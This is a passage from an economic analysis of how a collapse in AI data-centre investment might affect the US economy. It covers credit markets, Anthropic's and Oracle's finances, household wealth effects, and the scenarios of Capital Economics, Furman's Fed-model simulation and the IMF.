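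Credit prices show the same divide. Between early June and Wood's October report, the extra interest that investors demand from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose by 0.13 to 0.16 percentage points. That adds at most $16 million a year to the cost of a $10 billion bond, a negligible amount for a hyperscaler. Yields on debt from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, rose above 15%. Insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default for a year cost a record $261,000, which implies a more than 20% chance that Oracle defaults within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance expect a profit for taking the risk.

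Oracle's troubles centre on Project Jupiter, a huge data centre in New Mexico. Banks that had lent about $18 billion for it tried to sell the loan to investors, who offered 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. 吳 (2026), in *AI債務市場急凍*, names Jefferies among the banks that struggled to sell it. Jefferies warned about an AI bust in its research but was also helping to finance the boom, which is normal for an investment bank.

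Even weaker companies could mostly still borrow, though it cost them more. The bitcoin miner CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to offer 7.875% interest and sell its $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. But 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* found that no major deal had failed. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, did not predict a credit crunch and was more worried about a growing mismatch between the trillions that technology executives expect to raise over several years and what investors will want to hold.

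中财网 reports a forecast that the hyperscalers' free cash flow will reach a low of −$200 billion in 2027. By a rough calculation, if they could not borrow or sell shares that year, they would have to cut their planned capex from $993 billion to about $793 billion, which is still 10% more than in 2026. They would also have to suspend share buybacks, and probably dividends, and use their reserves to repay old bonds. If their operating cash flow also stopped growing, they could spend roughly what they spent in 2026.

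A complete halt in lending would therefore end the growth in hyperscaler spending, but it would not on its own cause a bust. It would do much more harm to neoclouds, developers, chip-financing vehicles and similar borrowers that have little other cash. These borrowers owe most of the AI debt, since hyperscalers account for only 40% of it by Goldman Sachs's count.

The calculation assumes that customers keep paying. If lenders and investors also stopped funding the AI labs, the hyperscalers would lose revenue just as they lost access to credit. Jefferies estimates that the labs might supply up to $14 billion of Google Cloud's $31 billion in quarterly revenue. Losing that revenue would cut Alphabet's operating cash flow by as much as a third and remove the reason for building many new data centres.

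### Can revenue catch up?

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks the boom will fail even if lenders are patient. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Storm (2025) argues that the industry cannot earn back more than $5 trillion of planned data-centre spending over five years, because customers will not pay enough for what Storm regards as modest services, inference costs are rising faster than revenue, and Chinese competitors will push prices down. Storm also points to debt secured on chips that soon lose their value, shortages of workers and electrical equipment, and diminishing returns from building ever larger models.

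A year later, the claim that customers won't pay looks much weaker. Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Companies would not have increased their spending twelvefold if the product had stopped improving. Mills notes that Anthropic also had positive free cash flow in the quarter, which contradicts Wood's claim that both laboratories were burning cash.

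Anthropic is still not safely profitable. It made an operating loss of $567 million, about three cents for every dollar of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss of $23.3 billion is less informative because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Growth from one quarter to the next slowed from about 144% to 47%.

The commitments are a bigger worry than the losses. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its latest quarterly rate, the company brings in $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $90 billion a year, more than it now takes in. Anthropic could manage that if its revenue grew 20% a quarter, which would lift the annual rate above $140 billion within a year. If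 growth stopped, it would have to renegotiate or default.

Industry-wide figures are less favourable. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue in that time. This comparison somewhat understates the return, since a data centre that opens in 2030 will earn most of its money later, but revenue also has to cover electricity and staff. Mills quotes Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, as saying that businesses may need a decade or two to redesign their operations around AI.

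Prices are falling too, as Storm expected. The average price of AI output fell by 52% between May and early October, according to data in Wood's report. Wood blames cheap Chinese models and cites OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose between models. In late September the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 76 trillion tokens a week and the leading American ones 14 trillion. Open Magazine gives Jefferies' figures for mid-July as 36 trillion and 7 trillion, so use of both roughly doubled in ten weeks and the American share barely changed. Most of the shift to Chinese models took place between April and July. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from a laboratory, as most large companies do.

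Slow revenue is more likely to cause gradual disappointment than a sudden stop in spending, because companies learn about it quarter by quarter. Spending could stop suddenly if the laboratories struggled to raise money because investors who had accepted losses for the sake of growth decided at the same time that the growth was over.

### Public opposition and other limits on building

The economist Paul Krugman expects financing problems and public hostility to hold back the AI boom. *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (Krugman, 2026) starts from a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that announced plans would produce the largest investment boom in US history relative to GDP. Krugman predicts that this will not happen, because lenders are becoming reluctant to lend and companies will have to postpone or cancel many of the projects.

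Public hostility can keep data centre projects from getting permits. Krugman cites polls in which most Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country. The buildings use a lot of water and electricity and provide few permanent jobs. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. In New Mexico, officials repeatedly refused permits for a gas pipeline that would supply Project Jupiter, so local opposition became a problem for Oracle's lenders as well.

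Morgan Stanley also expected high-yield borrowers to have more trouble with power and permits after the midterm elections in November. Lenders were likely to demand more compensation for construction risk, or a tenant with a better credit rating. The consultancy Oxford Economics, which Ma quotes, considered a nationwide pause unlikely and thought state and local governments would matter more, particularly in Texas, the Southeast and the Midwest. A developer that loses a permit in one county can try another, so local opposition mostly delays spending and raises costs.

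Krugman thinks the two obstacles together will greatly slow AI investment but not stop it completely, perhaps letting the bubble deflate instead of burst. The investment strategist Ed Yardeni, who is far more optimistic about AI, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the constraints "healthy". If they are right, the opposition that developers complain about makes the scenario Jefferies fears less likely, because a project that nobody starts cannot go bankrupt half-built.

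Delays hurt companies that have already borrowed, because a developer pays interest but collects no rent while a finished building waits for electricity. Storm says a very large data centre usually takes about two years to build and expects that to grow to seven or more. That would ruin many borrowers, but it seems pessimistic given that the hyperscalers raised their spending by 84% in a year.

### Commitments that keep the money flowing

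In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, gave the simplest argument against a sudden stop. He said many data-centre financings were "already committed for 2026" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why you shouldn’t worry about AI eating the stock market*). He was right about 2026, as spending continued through every market scare, but his remark covered only that year. A company that secured its loans in January can finish that year's buildings and still fail to raise money for the next ones. Apollo also has an interest in the matter, since it has arranged several of the largest chip deals.

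Contract backlogs give some protection for longer. If OpenAI and Anthropic paid nothing more, the four cloud companies would still have about $1.17 trillion of contracts with other customers, more than their total backlog a year earlier. Some of that is for ordinary cloud services that need few AI chips, but it would keep many data centres in use.

The hyperscalers' commitments make their spending harder to reverse. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of purchase commitments, leases and other obligations extending past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). It may not spend all of that money, because a company can usually delay a delivery or pay a supplier to cancel an order. But the penalties will make management hesitate before cutting. If revenue did collapse, the same commitments would make things worse, since the company would have to keep paying for capacity it no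 longer wanted.

### Pause, cancellation and default

"Collapse in AI capex" could mean that companies start no new projects, abandon projects under way, or fail to pay their debts.

Combining earlier estimates gives rough figures for the first two. Goldman Sachs put US AI investment in 2026 at $581 billion. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If US AI investment as a whole splits the same way, $378 billion goes to equipment and $203 billion to buildings and their power and cooling systems. The table is based on three assumptions: 90% of the equipment comes from abroad, all the building work is domestic, and a data centre takes two years to build.

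| | What stops | Direct loss of US output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in all new projects | Building work that companies had not begun | About 0.3% of GDP after one year | Gradual, over two years |
| Cancellation of all projects under way | Building work and equipment orders | About 0.75% of GDP | Two or three quarters |
| Default | Payments to lenders, landlords or suppliers | None at first | Days in credit markets, months in the wider economy |

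During a pause, builders keep working on the sites they have already started. If projects are spread evenly over the two years, half of the work remains after twelve months and a quarter after eighteen. Companies also keep buying servers to fill the buildings as they open. Forecasters and the central bank would have time to notice, and a partial pause would do even less harm.

Cancellation is closer to what Jefferies described. If companies cancelled everything within two quarters, the direct loss would lower annualised growth by about 1.5 percentage points in each quarter. That would leave little growth in an economy expanding at 2%, before counting lost wages, lower share prices or tighter credit. This is an extreme case because hardly anyone abandons a data centre that is nearly complete and has a tenant. A more realistic cancellation would begin with server orders, which are the easiest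 spending to stop because cutting them doesn't leave a half-finished building. Spending would then fall quickly, but server orders matter least to US GDP because most of the immediate loss would be in Taiwan and Mexico.

If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its lenders take over the chips and will probably keep renting them out as long as the rent exceeds the electricity bill. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, but many of those could be taken over without much effect on output. A default hurts growth when it makes lenders too afraid to lend to other builders, or when it forces them to cut back their lending.

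A sudden stop in spending can start before anyone misses a payment. In September 2026 Oracle told the developer of Project Jupiter that delays to the site's power supply were beyond Oracle's control, and tried to suspend or postpone some of its obligations on that basis. According to 董's sources, Oracle would still have to pay under the lease even if the site never received electricity. Lenders nevertheless began to examine the terms of other data-centre loans more closely, and one banker expected some lenders to ask for stronger protection.

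## Share prices and household spending

A collapse in AI investment would probably bring down AI shares too, and the households that own them would then spend less, a response economists call the wealth effect. Jefferies' 44% figure covers only investment, so it excludes this effect. In a serious bust, the wealth effect could hurt the economy more than the lost investment. If US households lost $15 trillion on their shares, commonly used estimates imply that their spending would fall by $225–405 billion a year, or 0.7–1.3% of GDP. By comparison, halving AI investment would directly reduce GDP by 0.2–0.5%.

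### How much Americans have in shares

Shares make up 35% of US households' net worth (what they own minus what they owe), up from 26% at the peak of the dot-com boom, according to *“互联网泡沫+次贷危机”，AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. If share prices halved today, as the S&P 500 roughly did after 2000, households would lose 17.5% of their net worth, compared with 13% then.

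The 35% figure fits other data fairly well. Econbrowser's *What Could Go Wrong?* puts household net worth at $172.9 trillion in September 2025, and 35% of that would be about $60 trillion of shares. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) valued the whole US stock market at around $80 trillion, which would leave a quarter for foreign investors and other owners.

*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), an article for the French central bank, gives a higher figure of nearly 40% of gross wealth. Using wealth before subtracting debts should make the percentage lower, so the figure probably includes more kinds of shares, such as stakes in private companies. The equivalent for French households is only 15%, so a stock market crash would hurt them much less.

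A $15 trillion loss from $60 trillion is a 25% fall. That would happen if AI-related companies, which make up nearly half of the S&P 500, lost half their value and other shares didn't move. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, an Atlanta Fed study by Mitra and Rapach (2026), shows five falls of more than 25% in the index since the mid-twentieth century.

Carbonaro (2026) reports in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* that about 62% of American adults own some shares, but the wealthiest tenth of households own roughly 88% of the shares. This concentration matters because rich households seem to adjust their spending much less than other households when their wealth changes.

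### How much spending changes per dollar

The most useful estimates come from three Federal Reserve Board economists. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, start from a simple equation:

spending = a × income + b × wealth

Here b is how much more households spend for each extra dollar of wealth. Government benefits are a separate term because the economists assume that households spend all of them. They fitted the equation to decades of quarterly data and found that b had fallen. They then split wealth by owner and type. The table shows rounded versions of their figures for shares and homes, as quoted by the accounting firm RSM (2026).

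| Kind of wealth | Extra spending per dollar |
|---|---|
| All household wealth, before 2012 | 3.3 cents |
| All household wealth, after 2012 | 2.7 cents |
| Wealth of the top fifth of households by income | 0.8 cents |
| Wealth of the other four fifths | 7.5 cents |
| Shares | 1.2 cents |
| Homes | 5.2 cents |

Most of the new wealth after the 2008 crisis went to the top fifth, who spend little of any gain. This explains nearly all of the fall from 3.3 to 2.7 cents.

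Menzie Chinn, the economist who writes Econbrowser, attributed the 2.7-cent figure to Bigot and Espic in November 2026 and described it as spending per dollar of share wealth. He had noted in July, in *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*, that Bigot and Espic relied on the Fed work. But the figure matches the Fed economists' estimate for all wealth, including homes, and is probably too high for shares alone.

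The Fed estimates support two different figures for shares. One is the direct estimate of 1.2 cents. The other combines the responses of the two income groups according to how many shares each owns. RSM's breakdown implies that the top fifth own about 80%:

0.8 × 0.8 cents + 0.2 × 7.5 cents ≈ 2.1 cents

In this version, households that own only a fifth of the shares would account for about 70% of any cut in spending. That is hard to believe. The 7.5-cent figure measures how those households respond to changes in all their wealth, much of which is in their homes.

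James Knightley of ING assumed 1.5 cents, arguing that wealth had become even more concentrated since 2020, but his figures don't support this. He puts the top fifth's share of wealth at 72%, and applying the Fed rates to a 72–28 split gives 2.7 cents again. To get 1.5, the other four fifths would have to own only about a tenth of all wealth. Still, 1.5 cents is a reasonable estimate for shares, because it lies between 1.2 and 2.1.

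Some estimates are much higher. Ma (2025) reported in Fortune that an extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025) says the effect has strengthened over 15 years, and attributes almost a third of the rise in consumer spending since the start of the pandemic to gains in wealth. Mitra and Rapach also find that the effect has strengthened.

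Part of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. Households now own far more shares relative to their spending, so a 10% fall in the market could affect spending more than it used to, even if households respond less to each dollar of lost wealth. This doesn't explain why Ma's figures, which are also in cents per dollar, contradict the decline that Beach and colleagues found.

Another problem with any estimate from national data is that share prices and spending can rise together without one causing the other, because people who expect good times bid up shares and also spend more. But Beach and colleagues point out that their estimate for the years before 2012 is close to results from panel studies, which follow many households or places over time.

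### Half of consumption growth in 2025?

Bigot and Espic asked how much of the growth in US consumption came from wealth. Their model explains each quarter's growth in consumption by changes in income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and the S&P 500. It also includes a long-run relationship between spending, income and wealth. If households spend more than that relationship implies, the model predicts slower consumption growth until spending returns to the implied level. Bigot and Espic fitted the model to data for 1990–2019 and then applied it to later years.

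They concluded that rising wealth accounted for around half of the 2.1% growth in consumption in 2025. Since consumption is nearly 70% of GDP, that would be about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth, close to what equipment and software investment contributed before subtracting imports. The French statistics office INSEE (2026) put the wealth effect for 2025 at only 0.1 points.

The size of the wealth gain provides a rough check on these estimates. If households spend 2.7 cents of each dollar gained, explaining half of consumption growth would require a gain of about $8 trillion. That is a 13% rise on $60 trillion of shares, which is plausible for 2025. With the same gain, INSEE's 0.1 points would imply that households spend less than half a cent per dollar, below even the Fed estimate for rich households. However, INSEE was discussing AI, so it may have counted only the part of the market's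 rise it attributed to AI. At 1.2 to 1.5 cents per dollar for shares, the 2025 contribution would be 0.3 or 0.4 points, roughly halfway between the two French estimates.

### Every year, or only once?

An estimate of 1.5 cents per dollar could mean that households spend 1.5 cents more every year, or 1.5 cents more in total. The difference is large if share prices stay low for a long time.

The Fed equation relates a year's spending to the wealth households have at the time, so an extra dollar of wealth raises spending every year that households still have it.

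Knightley treated the 1.5 cents of extra spending per dollar of gains as a total for the whole period. He multiplied it by the $33 trillion rise in household financial assets between late 2022 and mid-2026, a category that also includes bank deposits and bonds. That gave about $500 billion, which he spread over the period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. If the 1.5 cents is instead a yearly amount, as in the research he drew on, the gains were raising spending by about $500 billion a year by mid-2026, or 1.5% of GDP.

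Knightley's 0.44% is still valid as an estimate of what the rise in spending added to annual GDP growth. If yearly spending rose by $500 billion over three and a half years, it rose by about $143 billion each year, which added roughly 0.44 percentage points.

The next table uses the yearly meaning and a GDP of $32 trillion.

| Spending per dollar of wealth | Households lose $3 trillion | Households lose $15 trillion |
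|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cents (Fed estimate for shares) | $36 billion, 0.1% of GDP | $180 billion, 0.6% |
| 1.5 cents (Knightley's assumption) | $45 billion, 0.1% | $225 billion, 0.7% |
| 2.7 cents (Fed estimate for all wealth) | $81 billion, 0.3% | $405 billion, 1.3% |
| 5 cents (the figure Ma reported) | $150 billion, 0.5% | $750 billion, 2.3% |

GDP would fall by somewhat less than this, because some of the things households stopped buying would be imports. Growth would slow only while households were cutting back. After that, spending could grow again, but it would stay lower than it would otherwise have been until share prices recovered.

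If the Fed estimates are right, falling house prices would add to the damage, because spending responds about four times as strongly to a dollar of housing wealth as to a dollar of shares. But Bigot and Espic found no significant short-term effect of house prices once they accounted for credit. The housing boom is also mostly local. Carbonaro reports that a typical San Francisco home gained 17.2% in the year to October 2026, while national prices rose 2.1% in the year to September.

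### Menzie Chinn's analysis

On 6 November 2026, with AI shares already falling, Chinn examined how a reversal of the AI boom would affect GDP. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) begins with the national accounts, where imports of computers and chips offset much of what computer and software investment adds to GDP. Chinn left data-centre construction out of the calculation but says including it would not change the overall picture.

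Chinn also considers knock-on effects, such as laid-off builders spending less. A multiplier is the total change in output per dollar of the initial change. He reasons that if the multipliers for investment and imports are about the same, the end of the boom would be "close to a wash" for GDP. This may be slightly too reassuring, because he left out building work, the part of a data centre that relies least on imports.

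Companies are investing, he says, because they expect AI to be very profitable. Those expectations could fall if companies cannot finance their plans, or if investors come to expect less favourable government policy. Asset prices would then drop, and households, being less wealthy, would spend less than they otherwise would have.

As a benchmark rather than a forecast, Chinn assumes that the market does not recover in the fourth quarter, which would leave its value $3 trillion lower. If households spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, consumption would fall by about 0.4%. Consumption had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so it would still grow by about 2.1%. He concludes that, other things equal, this would not turn GDP growth negative, a view he calls "a sort of consensus". He adds that a disorderly fall in markets would probably raise uncertainty, which itself reduces spending,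 and he leaves the outcome open.

His conclusion would hold even if losses were much larger than $3 trillion. *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?* (Caldwell, 2026) puts average GDP growth at 2.3% over the first three quarters of 2026, compared with a year earlier. If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar they lose, they would have to lose about $27 trillion, or 45% of the value of their shares, to cancel all of that growth within a year. At 1.5 cents, they would have to lose over 80%.

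At 2.7 cents, a repeat of the S&P 500's fall after 2000 would be just large enough, although that fall took more than two years and the effect would be spread over a similar period. But the calculation holds everything else constant, and AI investment contributed to the 2.3%, so a smaller loss on shares would be enough if AI investment stopped growing.

Chinn does not estimate the effect of uncertainty, which is the hardest part to measure. People who fear losing their jobs may put off buying a car whether or not they own shares, and a company may delay hiring until it knows how bad things will get. The estimates in the table leave out these responses because they cover only how many cents spending changes for each dollar change in wealth.

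### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Share prices fell a long way in the six weeks after 6 October. These are the changes up to 20 November, as Carbonaro reports them:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Nearly −12% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −18% |
| Alphabet | −23.7% |
| Meta | −24.1% |
| Nvidia | −47.5% |

At first, mainly technology shares fell. Caldwell wrote on 5 November that an index of them had dropped around 9% in a month, while other US shares had done well. Scripps News' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a wipeout later that day for companies tied to building data centres. Investors were worried about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Two weeks later, the S&P 500 lost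 3.7% in a day and the Nasdaq's gains for the year disappeared, according to Troise and Veiga's *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and returned less than two weeks later. The shares rose 31.5% on the day he came back and fell 5.9% the next day, which left them about 35% below their early October price. The size of the jump suggests that much of Nvidia's fall reflected turmoil at the company rather than a loss of demand for its chips.

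The next large drop, on 4 December, was more clearly linked to revenue. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also attributes the drop to weak jobs data and a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late.

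A 12% fall on $60 trillion of shares would have cost households about $7 trillion by 20 November, more than twice Chinn's benchmark. If households cut yearly spending by 1.5 to 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would eventually fall by $110–195 billion a year, or 0.3–0.6% of GDP. The market then recovered part of the loss, and even after the drop on 4 December, the S&P 500 was only about 3% below its mid-June level. Households that don't watch the market closely may hardly have noticed a change.

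### Spending and hiring since October

The official figures show a weak autumn. The table combines data from BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) with job figures from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

| 2026 | Real consumer spending | Real income after tax | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | +0.1% | −0.2% | +3,000 |
| October | 0.0% | +0.5% | +144,000 |
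| November | Due 23 December | Due 23 December | −6,000 |

Household spending in October looks a little like a wealth effect, since households had more income and did not spend it. But the timing fits poorly, because spending had already slowed in September, while shares peaked on 6 October and much of their fall came in November. ABC News' *Shoppers slowed spending in October with high prices leading to caution* (2026) points to prices and economic uncertainty instead. Prices are a strong competing explanation, because consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October and average hourly pay rose only 3.0% in the year to November, so many workers were getting poorer whether or not they owned shares.

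The jobs figures are just as hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the shortfall to high interest rates and inflation. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the previous two months, mostly from September, so hiring had almost stopped before shares began to fall. Unemployment dropped to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025, but Knightley told reporters that this was more because people had left the workforce than because they had found jobs.

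The latest GDP growth figures cover the third quarter, which ended a week before share prices peaked, so they can't show any effect of the fall.

Even complete figures for November would probably not reveal a wealth effect of the expected size, because households take time to respond to a loss. If they cut their yearly spending by $110–195 billion in equal steps over twelve months, monthly growth in spending would be lower by 0.04 to 0.07 percentage points. BEA publishes that growth rate to the nearest 0.1 percentage point, and it often moves by more than that for other reasons.

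The autumn was also only a partial test of Jefferies' warning, because shares fell but companies kept building and the hyperscalers still planned to spend more in 2027. Knightley named construction and manufacturing as the only real bright spots in the November jobs report, and those industries would be among the first to lose work if AI investment collapsed.

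## Would a recession follow? Forecasters' scenarios and economists' surveys

Most forecasters who have studied an AI bust expect it to slow the US economy without causing a recession. They estimate that it would reduce a year's growth, currently a little over 2%, by about 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. But they generally assume that companies would cut spending gradually, or that lenders would keep lending to the rest of the economy. A faster and deeper bust could resemble the mild recession of 2001, and one that made credit scarce for ordinary businesses could be worse.

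### Slower growth in 2027, then a small fall

Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the consultancy Capital Economics, predicts that AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She calculates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. Such growth is possible, but it would disrupt existing businesses and jobs far more than AI has so far.

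These are Redwood's estimates for the United States:

| What happens | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI investment grows more slowly in 2027 | Growth 0.3 points lower |
| AI investment falls by 10% in 2028 | GDP about 0.1% lower |
| The S&P 500 ends 2027 17% below its October 2026 peak | GDP about 0.4% lower |

Neil Shearing, the firm's group chief economist, also puts the loss at 0.3 points. That figure leaves out the effect of a fall in share prices, which Redwood thinks would do slightly more damage than the lost investment. If both happened in the same year, growth would be about 0.7 points lower.

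The 0.3-point figure may also be too low, because it is Redwood's estimate of what AI investment added to growth in 2025. The net contribution in 2026 was probably larger, perhaps as much as 0.7 or 0.8 points in a typical quarter. If so, growth would fall by more than 0.3 points even if companies only stopped raising their spending.

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) gives the reasoning of Stephen Brown, Capital Economics' chief North America economist. Data centres take a long time to build, so work on current projects would continue even if companies planned fewer new ones. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, and technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer to lay off. Shearing adds that American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom. This time Taiwan and South Korea would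 suffer more. Redwood expects growth in 2027 to be about three percentage points lower in Taiwan and one point lower in South Korea.

Long construction times help only if customers still want AI services, and Brown makes the forecast conditional on that demand. A developer whose tenant can't pay has little reason to finish the building. Redwood says an abrupt collapse is not what Capital Economics expects, so the firm and Jefferies disagree mostly about how likely one is. The Capital Economics forecast is therefore weak evidence about how much a collapse would hurt.

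### Running the boom in reverse

Jason Furman, whose 92% figure made the economy look so dependent on AI in 2025, has since tried to estimate what would happen if the boom disappeared. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses FRB/US, a model Federal Reserve staff have relied on for forecasting since 1996. The model's 284 equations describe households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets.

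Furman first measured how far spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the excess was 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports, entered the rest into the model, and let the simulated Fed raise interest rates in response. He then added the gains in share prices.

| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
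|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boom alone, by late 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data-centre boom and share gains, by late 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data-centre boom alone, spending levels off, by end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data-centre boom alone, spending keeps rising, by end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

A quarter of 1.3% is about 0.3%, so the data-centre boom has raised GDP by roughly the value of the domestic work it directly pays for. Builders also add to GDP by spending their wages, but higher interest rates seem to reduce housing and other investment by about the same amount.

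In the model, rises and falls work in nearly the same way, so a bust looks like the boom in reverse, but faster. If the extra data-centre spending and the gains on AI shares both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession".

This scenario is much harsher than a 10% cut, and the simulated economy still withstands it. But a real bust may happen faster than the boom did, because companies took more than two years to build up this spending and frightened lenders can stop lending in a week. People in the simulation also form their expectations from past patterns in the data, so nobody panics. Furman says FRB/US is one model, not the definitive truth, and thinks the main risk lies in the stock market.

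### If the stock market collapses too

Strategists at the British bank Barclays described that risk in much stronger terms. MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Ajay Rajadhyaksha, the bank's global chairman of research, as calling strong consumer spending and company profits "irrelevant" if investors' bets on AI are truly unravelling. He wrote that most of the world's trillion-dollar companies depend on AI, so share prices would fall, households would become poorer, and "the mighty U.S. consumer could finally wobble".

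"Irrelevant" is too strong. Rajadhyaksha credits consumption with 1.8 points of US growth in 2026. If households cut their yearly spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar they lose, their share losses would have to reach about $38 trillion, nearly two thirds of the value of their shares, to cancel that contribution. Barclays doesn't expect a collapse. It calls the autumn sell-off a correction, forecasts US growth of 2.4% for 2027, and thinks companies will eventually build too many data centres, but not by then.

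The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated how much a collapse could reduce growth, but only for the world as a whole. Its main forecast, the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), came out in October and included a set of risk scenarios. In the worst of three AI scenarios, global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Wall Street Journal report. In that scenario, investors lose confidence because AI disappoints or earns far less than they expected. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens.

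The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely. In the best one, AI makes workers more productive and the economy grows strongly with little inflation. In the third, AI works as promised but chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive.

The worst scenario is much gloomier than Redwood's forecast for the same year because it combines an investment bust with a stock market crash. It would also subtract far more in one year than the IMF thinks AI is likely to add, although AI's gains would come every year. In January the IMF estimated that productivity gains from AI could raise global growth by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year over the medium term, according to fnnews (2026).

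The IMF is much less worried about a mere slowdown in the AI boom. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's main forecast already assumes a more moderate boom and still puts US growth at 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

### How lower interest rates would help

Furman's result includes the Fed's response, and Morningstar's forecast depends on it. Caldwell, writing for the firm in November 2026, argued that an AI spending crunch would be small enough for the Fed to offset. The worst case would be something like the 2001 recession, and probably even milder. This offset works in four steps:

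1. Companies spend less on data centres, and households that have lost money on shares spend less too.
2. Builders and businesses face less competition for electricians, chips, power and loans. Prices rise more slowly and bond yields fall.
3. The Fed has less inflation to worry about, so it cuts its interest rate, or at least stops raising it.
4. Mortgages and business loans become cheaper. People buy and build more houses, and companies go ahead with projects they could not afford before.

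For example, if the rate on a 30-year mortgage of $400,000 falls from 7% to 6%, the monthly payment drops by about $260. More families can then afford new houses, and some of the builders who lost work on data centres can build them.

In *There Are Three Paths Forward for the AI Boom*, Caldwell (2026) argues that AI has affected the economy mainly by raising interest rates and has had much less effect on inflation. An end to the boom would therefore bring rates down. Morningstar expects the Fed to resume cutting rates in 2027 and bring them to 2.5–2.75% by the end of 2028, 1.25 percentage points below their October 2026 level. It expects the yield on ten-year government bonds to fall from 5.1% to an average of 3.5% from 2029 onward.

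Bond yields moved in the direction Caldwell predicted that autumn. The ten-year yield had risen by 1.2 percentage points during 2026, then fell by about 0.4 points in the month after early October as investors lowered their expectations for AI spending. The fall may support his prediction, but investors often buy government bonds when shares fall, whatever the reason. In the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) also attribute the earlier rise in yields to expensive energy and worries about government debt, causes that an AI bust would not remove.

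### Has AI crowded out other investment?

The offset would work best if the AI boom has crowded out other investment by taking money, workers and materials that others would have used, because a bust would then free those resources. Myers West told the Senate committee that AI was pulling capital away from other productive sectors, that manufacturers would feel the pressure acutely, and that small businesses were already scaling back their investment plans.

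Furman's figures show that other investment has weakened. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of business premises other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22%.

The missing 0.7% of GDP is worth roughly $220 billion a year. If companies halved their AI investment in a bust, the direct loss of output would be 0.2–0.5% of GDP, which the missing 0.7% would more than replace if all of it came back.

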